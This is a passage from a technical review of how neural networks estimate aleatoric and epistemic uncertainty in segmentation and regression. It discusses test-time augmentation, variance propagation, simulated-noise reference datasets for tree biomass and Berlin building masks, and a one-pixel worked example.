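Augmentation raised the score by about one point, and dropout hardly changed it. The uncertainty maps differed more. With dropout, the uncertain pixels lay mostly along the border of the predicted mask, and some large mislabelled regions had low uncertainty. With augmentation, many of those regions became uncertain. Wang and colleagues also divided the standard deviation of the segmented volume by its mean to get one uncertainty value for a whole brain or tumour. This value rose more steeply with the segmentation error under augmentation than under dropout.

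Augmentation is therefore good at finding errors, but the uncertainty it measures isn't necessarily aleatoric. In the fetal scans, the vote over the transformed copies also corrected large errors in the single prediction. Every copy came from the same scan, so the copies added no new information about the patient. The scan must have contained enough information to place the outline roughly correctly, but the single prediction didn't use it. At those pixels, at least, the uncertainty was probably epistemic.

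The accuracy figures weakly support the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues trained each of six network designs with and without augmented images. In all six, test-time augmentation helped more when the network had been trained without augmentation. For the U-Net on fetal brains, it raised the Dice score by 1.38 points without training augmentation and 0.95 points with it. Better training thus removed part of the benefit, which it couldn't have done if the benefit came only from ambiguity in the scans. But most of these differences are small, and a gain in Dice score doesn't measure output spread.

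### The case for each name

Wang and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty about the model's parameters, and aleatoric uncertainty as uncertainty that depends on noise or randomness in the test image. They call the uncertainty measured by perturbing the input aleatoric because the weights stay fixed and only the image varies between runs, so the variation in the outputs must come from the image. Ayhan and Berens had also called it aleatoric earlier in 2018, for a network that classified photographs of the retina.

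Hu and colleagues argue, in a single sentence that doesn't mention Wang's paper, that Ayhan and Berens treat augmentation as part of the approximate posterior over networks, and so actually compute epistemic uncertainty. One can think of rotating the image by 30 degrees, segmenting it and rotating the mask back as a single function of the original image. Each angle then gives a slightly different network, and the spread of the outputs is disagreement between networks, which the variance split counts as epistemic.

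Counting the angle as a parameter is mathematically valid, but it doesn't determine whether the spread in predictions is epistemic. That depends on how much of the spread training can remove. A posterior over weights narrows as the training set grows, but the angles still cover the full circle after a million scans, so the spread can shrink only if the network learns to respond less to the angle.

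Valiuddin and colleagues put augmentation in their chapter on epistemic methods and describe it as "often mistakenly regarded as an aleatoric method". But they also show how it can give an estimate of each kind of uncertainty. They apply the entropy split to the random transformations instead of the weights, an approach they credit to Kahl and colleagues. The average entropy of the predictions for the transformed copies counts as aleatoric. Disagreement between those predictions counts as epistemic, because a network that predicts differently for a scan and its mirror image hasn't yet learned that the two should match.

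Suppose that four copies of a scan give one pixel a probability of 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4 of being brain. The average probability is 0.7, which has an entropy of 0.881 bits. The average entropy of the four predictions is 0.784 bits, and the remaining 0.097 bits are disagreement. The procedure of Wang and colleagues turns each probability into a label before counting, so it counts three labels for brain and one for not brain, which gives an entropy of 0.811 bits. Each label has zero entropy, so in the review's split all 0.811 bits are disagreement. Wang and colleagues therefore call aleatoric the quantity that Valiuddin and colleagues call epistemic. If all four copies had given a probability of 0.6, the labels would have agreed and the estimate would have been zero, even though each prediction has an entropy of 0.971 bits.

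When flips and rotations change a network's predictions, the spread is better interpreted as epistemic uncertainty. A rotation is reversible, so apart from small interpolation errors the rotated scan contains the same information as the original. If every orientation is equally common in the population, a Bayes-optimal classifier gives a piece of tissue the same probability in every orientation, however blurred the border is. Any spread in a real network's predictions comes from a symmetry that it hasn't fully learned.

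If some orientations are rare in the training set, rotating a scan may instead produce an image unlike any in that set. Cangalovic and colleagues rotated their liver scans by 180 degrees to create a distribution shift and test epistemic estimates. Rotation can hardly be a source of aleatoric uncertainty in one study and epistemic uncertainty in another unless the studies differ in some other way, such as the range of orientations in their training data.

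Added noise is harder to classify as aleatoric or epistemic. The argument from symmetry doesn't apply to it, because noise hides detail that no network can restore and so is not reversible. The brain experiments don't show how much of the spread came from the noise, because every run combined it with flips, rotations and changes of scale.

Kahl and colleagues point out that the two papers behind the aleatoric reading offered no theoretical or empirical evidence that augmentation captures aleatoric uncertainty, and that Hu and colleagues didn't validate the opposite claim either. The fetal scans could not have provided a direct test because they had only one mask per image. One radiologist outlined each brain and a more senior one corrected the outline where they disagreed, which left no record of the disagreement. Hu and colleagues did have several outlines per image, but they used them to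 test their own method, not augmentation. Kahl and colleagues later included augmentation in their benchmark and found it to be a useful lightweight alternative to ensembles, but that finding doesn't establish which kind of uncertainty it measures.

The same confusion appears in software. MONAI, a medical imaging library, includes a version of this method and cites the paper by Wang and colleagues, which has "aleatoric" in its title. But MONAI's documentation recommends the method for computing "network uncertainty".

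### Passing the variance through the layers

Running a network on 20 copies of an image takes about 20 times as long as running it once. If the copies differ only by noise of a known size, a program can instead calculate in a single run how the noise spreads through the network. *Lightweight Probabilistic Deep Networks* (Gast and Roth, 2018) did this for networks with fixed weights, using assumed density filtering. *A General Framework for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (Loquercio, Segu and Scaramuzza, 2019) adapted the method for robots and combined it with dropout.

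Loquercio and colleagues assume that the sensor noise is Gaussian and that its variance is known from the manufacturer's specifications or from calibration. Every pixel then enters the network as a mean and a variance instead of a single number, and every layer computes new means and variances from those it receives. When a layer forms a weighted sum, the means combine in the usual way and the variances combine with squared weights:

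variance out = Σ w² × variance in.

For inputs with variances of 0.04 and 0.01 and weights of 2 and −3, the output variance is 4 × 0.04 + 9 × 0.01 = 0.25. Most networks also contain steps that set negative values to zero. Such a step turns a Gaussian input with mean 0 and variance 1 into an output with mean 0.40 and variance 0.34. The output is no longer Gaussian, but the method keeps only its mean and variance and treats it as Gaussian in the next layer. Loquercio and colleagues call the variance of the last layer's output "data uncertainty", or aleatoric uncertainty.

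The calculation treats the values within a layer as independent, although neighbouring values in an image network depend on many of the same pixels. Suppose two values carry identical noise with a variance of 1 and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The noise cancels and the true variance is 0, but the method gives 2. *Intrinsic uncertainties and where to find them* (2021) mentions the practical drawback that the programmer must replace every layer with a probabilistic version. It also notes that other researchers have used assumed density filtering to learn distributions over weights. The technique can propagate either kind of variance, so its result is not necessarily aleatoric.

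A simpler approximation keeps track of the dependence between values. If the noise is small, the network behaves almost like a linear function near the image, and

output covariance ≈ J Σ Jᵀ.

Σ is the covariance of the input noise. J is the Jacobian, the matrix of how much each output changes per unit change in each pixel. Diamzon and Venturi (2025), in *Uncertainty propagation in feed-forward neural network models*, derive the formula by replacing each nonlinear activation function with a straight line that matches it at the noise-free input.

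Take a score difference between building and background that depends on two pixels, with slopes of 3 and −2, and let each pixel have independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Then

J Σ Jᵀ = (3² + 2²) × 0.1² = 0.13,

so the score difference has a standard deviation of 0.36. If its value without noise is 1, the building probability is 0.73 and varies by about 0.07. If both pixels instead receive the same disturbance, such as a flicker in the lighting, the effects largely cancel. The variance is then (3 − 2)² × 0.1² = 0.01, and the standard deviation of the score difference is only 0.1.

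Diamzon and Venturi found the straight-line approximation accurate even for large disturbances, because the errors from different layers of a deep network tend to cancel. But their networks mapped one mathematical function to another rather than segmenting images. A segmentation network's output can change abruptly near a border, where the approximation may be much less accurate.

The names are disputed because the output variance in the formula depends on both Σ, which describes the sensor, and J, which describes the trained network. A second network with slopes a tenth as large would give an output variance a hundred times smaller for the same image and sensor. Even someone who knows Σ perfectly therefore still needs a reason to think that J is right.

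Loquercio and colleagues add the two kinds of uncertainty together. They run the network 20 times with dropout, and each run *t* gives a mean μₜ and a noise variance vₜ:

total variance = average of vₜ + variance of μₜ.

They tested this on predicting steering angles from a car's camera, predicting how objects in a video will move, recognising objects and controlling a simulated drone. For the video task, they assumed noise typical of the camera and scored the predicted variances by the negative log-likelihood, where lower is better. Their method scored 4.07, compared with 5.28 for Kendall and Gal's learned noise. On the steering task it was slightly worse, at −1.0 against −1.1. Nobody knew the true variances, and these scores depend only on the total variance, so we can't tell from them whether each of the two terms measures the kind of uncertainty it is named after.

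Loquercio and colleagues say that strong sensor noise can increase model uncertainty, especially if the network was not trained on such noise. They present this as an advantage of their method, because μₜ already accounts for the noise and the second term can grow with it. But it also means that noise added to the input can increase both parts of the total.

### Flips, video frames and shifted boxes

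More recently, researchers have mostly studied how useful these variations are, not whether to call them aleatoric or epistemic. *U-SEG*, published in May 2026, compares three ways of getting several predictions from one trained network: dropout, augmentation by flipping and rescaling, and predictions for up to five earlier frames of the same video. A separate program estimates how the scene has moved and shifts the earlier predictions to line up with the current frame. The researchers combined these methods and varied the number of samples, then tested the resulting 39 configurations on real and simulated street scenes.

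Earlier frames of a real video are the closest of the three to repeating an exposure, because the camera's noise is new in every frame. But the car also moves between frames, and aligning them introduces errors. Using earlier frames worked extremely well for detecting unfamiliar objects, though the researchers attribute this partly to their set-up, in which the unfamiliar object appeared only in the current frame, so any comparison with earlier frames revealed it.

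No source of variation was always best. Combining augmentation with dropout improved calibration in ordinary segmentation, but elsewhere a combination usually performed at roughly the average of its parts. In panoptic segmentation, which also separates individual objects of the same class, the plain network without sampling flagged failures best.

The researchers left Gaussian noise out of their augmentations because it made performance significantly worse. They believe this happened because the network had not seen such noise in training. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, trained their networks with the same noise they used in testing. The same level of simulated noise can therefore be familiar to one network and a distribution shift for another, so the spread in predictions it causes could mean different things.

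In *Towards Integrating Uncertainty for Domain-Agnostic Segmentation*, Brouwers, Xing and Timans (2025) compare four ways to estimate uncertainty in Segment Anything, a general-purpose model trained on more than a billion masks. A user marks an object, for instance by drawing a box around it, and the model outlines it. The four methods are altering the image, shifting the box, drawing the last layer's weights from a Laplace approximation, and training an extra output to predict the variance. The researchers test these methods on eight datasets of difficult cases, including shadows, glass, camouflaged animals and CT scans.

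For the first three, they average the predictions and take the entropy of the average. They call the result predictive uncertainty, "rather than claiming distinct origins". That caution is justified, because the entropy of an average is total uncertainty whether the image, the box or the weights varied. The uncertainty maps generally correlated with the model's errors at above 0.5, and the correlation was highest for the Laplace approximation, which varies the weights.

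Shifting the box also changes the input, but it has little to do with the sensor. The box specifies which object the user means, so it is more like an instruction to an annotator. If the model outlines a cup for one box and the cup with its saucer for a slightly larger one, the photograph may be clear and the ambiguity may be only in the request.

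## How is simulated noise used to compute a reference for aleatoric uncertainty?

To score an uncertainty estimate, researchers need a reference uncertainty, a value that they treat as the true one. They can't look this value up, as they can look up a city's building records to check a predicted mask. Wang and colleagues, the group that rendered aerial views of Berlin, use simulated noise to compute reference values for Earth observation, the study of the planet from satellites and aircraft. They cite a review of more than 500 datasets in that field and report that none of them was designed for testing uncertainty.

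The case for simulating noise is reasonable. A prediction can be wrong because of noise in the observation, noise in the training data or a model with the wrong structure. Experimenters who add noise to a clean input know exactly how large it is and can repeat the measurement as often as necessary. If a perfect model processes each noisy input, its outputs can vary only because of the added noise. Other researchers can then use that variation as a reference for scoring their own methods.

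The group built two datasets on this principle, one for estimating tree mass and one for finding buildings. A third dataset uses expert votes instead of simulated noise. Wang and colleagues submitted the paper to *IEEE Geoscience and Remote Sensing Magazine* in December 2024, and the Munich Center for Machine Learning still lists it as a preprint.

### Trees that obey an equation

The tree dataset, RegressionUQ, starts from an equation for estimating the dry mass of a tropical tree without felling it:

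B = 0.0673 × (ρD²H)^0.976.

B is the tree's above-ground mass in kilograms, ρ the wood density in grams per cubic centimetre, D the trunk diameter in centimetres and H the height in metres. The equation comes from *Improved allometric models to estimate the aboveground biomass of tropical trees* (2014), in which Chave, Búrquez and colleagues analysed 4,004 felled trees from 58 sites. Wang and colleagues set the density to 0.65 for every tree, which gives a mass of 629 kg for a tree 20 metres tall with a trunk 30 centimetres across.

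Next, the program adds Gaussian errors to the diameter and the height. The standard deviation of each error is a fixed fraction α of the true value, from 1% to 20%. Because the equation squares the diameter, a 1% error in diameter changes the mass by about 2%, while a 1% error in height changes it by about 1%. For small independent errors,

relative error in B ≈ 0.976 × α × √(2² + 1²) ≈ 2.2α.

At α = 0.10 the error is about 22%, or 137 kg for this tree.

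Wang and colleagues argue that this direct calculation doesn't give a realistic reference for a neural network. A tree recorded as 20 metres tall may actually be 18 or 22 metres tall. The training data contain both cases, so the same measurements appear with different masses, and the network can only learn the mixture. To estimate the spread of this mixture, they simulated 20,000² (400 million) noisy trees at each noise level. At each point, they calculated the variance of the equation's output around the true value over 800 neighbouring points, then smoothed the results with a fitted curve.

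Pooling the trees this way brings the reference closer to aleatoric uncertainty as defined earlier. Direct propagation describes how much the calculated mass would vary if someone measured one tree many times, but a forester with a single pair of measurements needs to know how much the true mass varies among all the trees that could have produced them.

### Uncertainty estimates for the trees

The dataset has 40,000 simulated trees, 80% of them for training, and excludes trees heavier than about 2.2 tonnes. Wang and colleagues divided the range of diameters and heights into a five-by-five checkerboard and assigned alternate squares to training and testing, so the networks had to predict masses for tree sizes they hadn't seen. The networks were trained on noisy measurements paired with exact masses, then tested on measurements with no added noise.

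The researchers tested two methods on small networks: Kendall and Gal's learned variance, and a version that adds the noise propagation of Loquercio and colleagues. The table gives the root mean square error of the predicted mass and of the predicted aleatoric uncertainty, both as relative errors in per cent.

| Noise level α | Mass, Kendall and Gal | Uncertainty, Kendall and Gal | Mass, Loquercio | Uncertainty, Loquercio |
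| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 5.8 | 999.3 | 8.3 | 931.4 |
| 0.05 | 7.8 | 133.9 | 11.1 | 141.7 |
| 0.10 | 14.0 | 23.3 | 15.4 | 20.3 |
| 0.15 | 24.5 | 63.5 | 19.4 | 48.0 |
| 0.20 | 28.6 | 96.4 | 30.6 | 87.9 |

The uncertainty estimates are fairly accurate only at a noise level of 0.10. At 0.01, their typical error is about ten times the size of the reference. R² compares the squared errors with those from giving every tree the average reference value. It is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for estimates no better than that average. For Kendall and Gal's method at the lowest noise level, R² is −55.3, which means the squared errors are about 56 times as large as those from using the average.

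The problem at low noise is partly due to the networks' own prediction errors. A 1% measurement error changes a tree's calculated mass by only about 2%, but the first network's predictions have an error of 5.8% even when the measurements are exact. Its variance output is trained on the difference between the predicted and true mass, which includes this prediction error. Training also switched off 10% of the units at random, and the learned variance has to account for the resulting fluctuations. Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to the mixing of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and to a loss function that works poorly at very low and very high noise.

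They also calculated, for each test tree, the correlation between the estimates at the five noise levels and the reference values. For 90% of the trees, it was above 0.954 with Kendall and Gal's method and above 0.947 with the other. The estimates therefore rise with the noise almost as they should, even though they can be wrong by a factor of ten. But a high correlation is easy to get with only five rising values. For example, the numbers from 1 to 5 have a correlation of 0.98 with their squares.

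Still, comparing the methods against reference values made it possible to see that Kendall and Gal's estimates had the larger errors but followed the changes in noise more closely. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest correcting the bias in these estimates, either in the network or afterwards.

To test whether epistemic uncertainty was causing the errors, the researchers retrained the networks on more trees at a noise level of 0.10.

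| Training data | Mass, Kendall and Gal | Uncertainty, Kendall and Gal | Mass, Loquercio | Uncertainty, Loquercio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ×1 | 14.0 | 23.3 | 15.4 | 20.3 |
| ×4 | 13.6 | 22.2 | 13.1 | 22.0 |
| ×16 | 10.4 | 20.9 | 12.7 | 19.4 |

With 16 times as much data, Kendall and Gal's method had about a quarter less error in mass but only a tenth less error in uncertainty. For the other method, the uncertainty error rose at first and ended just one percentage point lower. Wang and colleagues conclude that these methods can barely separate the two kinds of uncertainty, and that learning the uncertainty takes far more data than learning the mass. The second conclusion may be too optimistic, because the small size of the networks or dropout could also explain why the uncertainty error barely fell, and more data wouldn't remove either cause.

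### How true is the equation?

The tree equation is exactly right for the simulated trees, because the program used it to calculate their masses. Real trees with the same diameter, height and wood density can have very different masses. Ploton, Barbier and colleagues (2016), in *Closing a gap in tropical forest biomass estimation*, put the equation's average error for a single tree at 50%. Much of the variation comes from the branches and leaves, which made up between 3% and 88% of a tree's mass in their sample of 673 felled trees.

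A forester who knows only the three measurements would still face that uncertainty with a perfect tape measure. If the two are independent, a natural variation of 50% and a measurement error of 22% combine to roughly 55%. Measurement noise of 10% therefore adds little to the aleatoric uncertainty of a real tree, although it causes all of the aleatoric uncertainty in RegressionUQ.

Ploton and colleagues also report that the equation underestimates the mass of trees above 30 tonnes by about 20% on average, but this doesn't affect the dataset because it leaves out such large trees. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the equation is too simple but treat it as true for the benchmark. This is reasonable for comparing methods, as long as the reference isn't taken to be the uncertainty of trees in a forest.

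### Galaxies with a known sum

A month before Wang's paper, *DeepUQ* (Nevin, Ćiprijanović and Nord, 2024) used the same idea with even simpler functions. In one test, the network predicted a point on a straight line. In another, it predicted the sum of the pixel values in a simulated 32 × 32 pixel image of a galaxy. Independent noise with standard deviation σ on each of the 1,024 pixels gives their sum a standard deviation of √1,024 × σ, or 32σ, which the paper used as the true uncertainty.

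Nevin and colleagues compared an ensemble of ten networks with deep evidential regression, in which one network outputs the parameters of a distribution over possible means and variances. Both methods gave higher uncertainty estimates when the noise was stronger. The researchers counted an estimate as well calibrated if the true value lay within one standard deviation of the mean prediction over the test set. The ensemble met this standard in seven of twelve experiments and the evidential network in two. Results were worst for the galaxy images with strong pixel noise.

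The reference may cause some of that last discrepancy. Suppose a galaxy covers only 100 of the 1,024 pixels and the rest are black sky. A network that has learned to recognise the galaxy can add up those 100 pixels and ignore the noise elsewhere, which gives an error of 10σ instead of 32σ. An uncertainty estimate of 10σ would then be correct for that network's prediction, but would look far too low next to the propagated 32σ. Even when the function is known exactly, propagating noise through it doesn't necessarily give the uncertainty that remains given the noisy image and knowledge of what such images normally contain.

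### Six million pictures of Berlin

For SegmentationUQ, the building dataset, Wang and colleagues used a trained U-Net in place of an equation, because no equation turns an aerial photograph into a building mask. They began with the 10,000 rendered patches of Berlin, which they treat as nearly noise-free because the underlying 3D models and aerial images are of high quality. The virtual camera pointed straight down from a height of 150 metres.

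They then altered each patch in three ways. Gaussian noise imitates the electronic noise of a sensor, and Poisson noise imitates the random arrival of photons in dim light. For the third, the program tilted the camera by a random angle and rendered the scene again, so that walls came into view and hid parts of the ground. Each kind of alteration has four levels, labeled 1, 2, 4 and 8, with 50 random versions per level. For 10,000 patches, that makes 6 million images.

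For the camera, the levels are standard deviations in degrees. The Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 255n on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Its levels are probably values of n in percent, which would give standard deviations from about 2.6 to 20. They can't be values of n itself, since at n = 1 the noise would be as large as the whole scale and would hide the image.

### From fifty noisy copies to one number

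The researchers trained the U-Net only on clean images. To compute the reference for one patch at one noise level, the program carries out these steps:

1. It runs the U-Net on the 50 noisy copies of the patch and records the two scores, building and background, at every pixel.
2. At each pixel, it calculates the mean and variance of each score over the 50 copies.
3. It draws new scores from Gaussian distributions with those means and variances.
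4. It applies the softmax to every draw, which gives a collection of building probabilities and a matching collection of background probabilities.
5. It calculates the entropy of each collection.
6. It averages the entropies over both classes and all 262,144 pixels.

Suppose the building score at some pixel has a mean of 1 over the noisy copies, the background score has a mean of 0, and both have a standard deviation of 1. If the program draws the two scores independently, their difference has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.41. Differences one standard deviation below and above that mean give building probabilities of 0.40 and 0.92. The entropy in step 5 depends on how widely these probabilities are spread.

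Drawing the scores independently can distort the result because it discards any relation between them. Noise that makes a pixel look more like a roof may well raise the building score while lowering the background score. If the two scores always move by equal amounts in opposite directions, the true standard deviation of their difference is 2, not 1.41. If they always rise and fall by the same amount, their difference never changes and the probability stays at 0.73 in every copy, but independent draws would still make it vary. Taking the 50 softmax values directly from the noisy copies would avoid this problem, but would provide only 50 values.

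### An entropy of more than one bit

Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori built the resampling method on Kendall and Gal's noisy scores in *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2022). They keep the learned variances and take the entropy of the averaged softmax values. They recommend at least 100 draws, because with fewer the sampling error can change which class is most likely.

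Wang and colleagues change both parts. The variance comes from the noisy copies instead of from training, and the program doesn't average the softmax values before taking the entropy. It takes the entropy of their distribution. Since a probability can be any number between 0 and 1, a calculation of this kind has to divide the scale into intervals and count how many values fall into each. (The continuous form of entropy would not explain the published numbers, because for values between 0 and 1 it is never positive.)

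The table compares the two entropies for four imaginary pixels, in bits, with the scale divided into ten intervals.

| Building probabilities over the draws | Entropy of their average | Entropy of their distribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Always 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Half 0.05, half 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 1.00 | 3.32 |

The entropy of the average measures uncertainty about the label. With two possible labels, it can't exceed 1 bit, or 0.69 with natural logarithms. The entropy of the distribution measures how much the network's output varies from draw to draw, and its upper limit depends on the number of intervals. With twenty intervals instead of ten, the last pixel in the table would score 4.32 bits.

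In the results below, the highest value is 2.68, and the reference reaches 1.64. These are averages over whole patches, so some pixels must have scored higher. The values measure how unstable the output is under noise, and they are too high to be the entropy of a label that is either building or background. A pixel with a building probability of exactly 0.5 in every copy counts as perfectly certain, as it does with an ensemble's standard deviation.

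Wang and colleagues chose this measure because they wanted to compare the full distribution of softmax values, and reducing each output to a building-or-not label would have discarded much of it. Ideally, they would have measured the distance between the predicted and reference distributions, but they use entropy as a simpler summary. Entropy is a workable way to compare two spreads, but readers may confuse "aleatoric entropy" with the expected entropy in the usual split, which takes its highest possible value for the pixel whose softmax value is always 0.5.

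### The results for Berlin

Wang and colleagues scored two methods against the reference. The first was again Kendall and Gal's, with the learned variances in place of those from the noisy copies. The second was the test-time augmentation developed for the fetal brain scans. Each cell of the table gives the reference, Kendall and Gal's estimate, and the augmentation estimate, in that order.

| Level | Gaussian noise | Poisson noise | Camera angle |
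| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.003 / 0.011 / 0.063 | 0.003 / 0.011 / 0.063 | 0.003 / 0.011 / 0.063 |
| 1 | 0.225 / 0.285 / 0.229 | 0.209 / 0.317 / 0.235 | 0.005 / 0.013 / 0.086 |
| 2 | 0.512 / 0.604 / 0.758 | 0.403 / 0.602 / 0.449 | 0.141 / 0.207 / 0.190 |
| 4 | 0.906 / 1.471 / 1.398 | 1.064 / 1.464 / 1.125 | 0.474 / 0.489 / 0.525 |
| 8 | 1.583 / 1.812 / 2.284 | 1.636 / 2.276 / 2.680 | 1.279 / 1.341 / 1.346 |

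All the estimates rise with the noise level and exceed the reference. The estimates are closest to the reference for the camera angle, where both methods are within about 5% at the highest level. Under Poisson noise at the same level, the estimate from augmentation is 64% above the reference. The reference at level 0 is close to zero because identical copies of a patch produce identical scores.

The researchers summarise the agreement with R² and the root mean square error (RMSE). The R² values are very high, but they match the square of the correlation between the estimates and the reference over the five noise levels, so they don't mean the same thing as in the tree experiment. Doubling every estimate would not change this correlation. The table also gives values calculated from the published averages with the stricter formula, which produced −55.3 for the trees.

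| Noise | Method | Reported R² | Stricter R² | RMSE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian | Kendall and Gal | 0.943 | 0.75 | 0.277 |
| Gaussian | Augmentation | 0.994 | 0.49 | 0.399 |
| Poisson | Kendall and Gal | 0.9996 | 0.66 | 0.352 |
| Poisson | Augmentation | 0.941 | 0.39 | 0.469 |
| Camera angle | Kendall and Gal | 0.998 | 0.99 | 0.041 |
| Camera angle | Augmentation | 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.063 |

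Under Poisson noise, Kendall and Gal's method has an almost perfect reported R², but its estimates at levels 1 to 8 are between 38% and 52% too high. The estimates are close to a constant multiple of the reference, so they would be useful for ranking noise levels but would mislead anyone who needed the amount of aleatoric uncertainty.

Wang and colleagues conclude that Kendall and Gal's method did better overall, and it did have the lower RMSE for all three kinds of noise. They also write that it had the better R² for every kind except Gaussian, but the values they report put it ahead only for Poisson noise. These differences in R² mean little, because each comparison has only five points, one of which always comes from the same clean images.

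Averaging over the patch also hides where the uncertainty is. Suppose noise makes the U-Net's output unstable along the edges of roofs, and another method finds the same total uncertainty in the middle of car parks. Both would get the same score, so the second method would appear perfect.

Test-time augmentation works in much the same way as the reference procedure, so close agreement between them could mean only that two similar calculations give similar answers. Kendall and Gal's method is a more independent check because it learns its variances from labels.

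### A trained network in place of the truth

The method depends on the U-Net behaving like a perfect model. Wang and colleagues accept that ruling out epistemic uncertainty requires a true physical model, and that a neural network isn't one. They therefore train the network on many clean images, which they believe minimises its epistemic uncertainty because it is then well trained and fits its data.

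They are more cautious in their conclusion, where they write that isolating aleatoric uncertainty requires passing the noisy inputs through a true model. They say this may be feasible where the physics is well understood, but is "impossible to achieve for problems like classification and segmentation". An inaccurate model mixes the two kinds of uncertainty, which they report seeing in both the tree and the building experiments. They suggest more training data as the remedy.

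The tree experiment gives some idea of how well that remedy works. Even with two inputs, a known equation and 16 times as much data, the uncertainty estimates were still wrong by about 20%. Wang and colleagues could measure that error because the equation supplied a reference that didn't depend on any network. They have no such check for Berlin, because the U-Net produces the reference. If the U-Net is too sensitive to noise, the reference is too high, and a method that estimated the uncertainty correctly would score worse because its estimates fell below the reference.

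They also treat the trees and the buildings inconsistently. For the trees, they rejected direct propagation because a network learns from pooled noisy data, in which different trees can produce the same measurements. For the buildings, they propagate each scene's noise directly through the network and never pool the different scenes that could have produced the same noisy image. The U-Net could not have learned from such a pool either, because its training images were all clean. Adding more clean images can make it better at segmenting clean images, but it doesn't show the network which labels go with noisy images.

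## What does the output spread under added noise measure?

The procedure behind the Berlin reference adds noise to a clean image many times and records how the U-Net's output varies. Someone using such a network has the opposite problem. They have one noisy photograph, don't know what the clean version looked like, and want to know how certain the label is given that photograph. The noise is the same in both problems, but the answers differ, as an image with only one pixel shows.

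### From clean to noisy, and back

Call the clean image x₀, the noisy image that the sensor records x, and the label y. The noise model p(x | x₀) gives the probability of each noisy image for a given clean one. The simulation holds x₀ fixed, draws many noisy images from this distribution and runs the network *f* on each:

output spread = how much f(x) varies when x comes from p(x | x₀).

Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread of p(y | x). Here x is fixed and x₀ is unknown. To calculate it, one has to consider every clean image that could have produced x, weight each by its probability, and see which labels they have:

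p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x₀) p(x₀ | x).

The sum runs over the clean images, and Bayes' rule supplies the weights:

p(x₀ | x) = p(x | x₀) p(x₀) / p(x).

The first formula assumes that the noise doesn't depend on the label once the clean image is fixed. Statisticians call such an error non-differential, as Sherlock, Boon and colleagues (2026) explain in *Does Timing Matter?*, a study of measurement error in biology. The assumption is reasonable for a camera because its electronics respond the same way to a roof and a pavement of the same brightness.

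Aleatoric uncertainty and the output spread both depend on the noise model. Aleatoric uncertainty also depends on the labels and on p(x₀), which describes how common each clean scene is. The output spread involves neither of these and depends instead on the network, which has no effect on aleatoric uncertainty.

### One pixel

Suppose that an image consists of one pixel. Its clean brightness is either 0 or 1, both are equally common, and the label equals the brightness, so a clean image leaves no doubt. The sensor then adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.5. Bayes' rule gives

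p(y = 1 | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − 0.5) / σ²)).

| Recorded brightness | Probability of label 1 | Aleatoric uncertainty (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| 1.5 | 0.98 | 0.13 |

A reading of 0.5 is halfway between the two clean values, so it gives no information about the label. A reading of 1.5 would be very unusual for a dark pixel, so it leaves little doubt about the label. The aleatoric uncertainty, averaged over all the readings the sensor produces, is 0.51 bits.

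Suppose a classifier trained only on clean images labels a pixel 1 if its brightness exceeds some threshold. The clean images contain only zeros and ones, so any threshold between 0 and 1 classifies every pixel correctly. The table shows what happens when the simulation adds noise.

| Threshold | Dark pixels that change label | Bright pixels that change label | Output spread for a dark pixel (bits) |
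| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 34.5% | 5.5% | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 0.63 |
| 0.8 | 5.5% | 34.5% | 0.31 |

The last column gives the entropy of the labels the classifier assigns to the noisy copies. For the same dark pixel and sensor, this entropy varies by a factor of three. More clean data can't show which value is right, because it only adds zeros and ones. Wang and colleagues' clean-trained U-Net has the same problem, because its response to noisy images may depend on chance or on details such as the architecture and the learning rate.

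Averaging the spread over dark and bright pixels only hides the problem. The classifier mislabels 20.0% of noisy pixels with a threshold of 0.2 and 15.9% with a threshold of 0.5, but the average spread is slightly lower for the less accurate threshold, at 0.62 bits compared with 0.63. Both values exceed the true average of 0.51 bits because a threshold discards useful information. It treats readings of 0.51 and 1.5 alike, although the second is much stronger evidence for a bright pixel.

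The spread can be zero while the uncertainty is high. A classifier that outputs label 1 for every image has no spread at any noise level, even though the noise still hides the true label. A network trained on Berlin might behave this way in some dense blocks, labeling everything as building, though not across the whole city. The spread is also zero for a noiseless photograph of a carport that only half of the annotators label as building. The label has 1 bit of uncertainty, but there is no sensor noise to simulate, so every copy is identical.

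### Distance from the decision boundary

In the one-pixel example, the spread is a measure of distance. If a fraction *p* of the noisy copies keep the original label, then

distance from the clean brightness to the threshold = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a fraction into a number of standard deviations of a Gaussian. With a threshold of 0.5, a bright pixel keeps its label in 84.1% of copies. This corresponds to one standard deviation, or a distance of 0.5. With a threshold of 0.2, it keeps its label in 94.5% of copies, which corresponds to 1.6 standard deviations, or a distance of 0.8. Both distances are correct, and neither says anything about how a bright pixel and a dark pixel come to produce the same reading.

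In a real network, the boundary between two labels is a complicated surface in the space of all images, but the number of noisy copies that change label still indicates how close the image is to it. When the noise is small, the formula JΣJᵀ gives similar information using the network's slope at the image instead of a count of changed labels.

Researchers also use this operation, called randomized smoothing, to defend networks against tampering. As *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) explains, the smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to an image many times and returns the label that the original classifier outputs most often. If that label is frequent enough among the outputs, a theorem guarantees that no change to the image smaller than a certain radius can alter the result. The program estimates the label frequencies from a limited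 number of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence. For segmentation, the program can repeat this procedure for each pixel, and *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) describes reusing the same noisy copies for all pixels to save computation.

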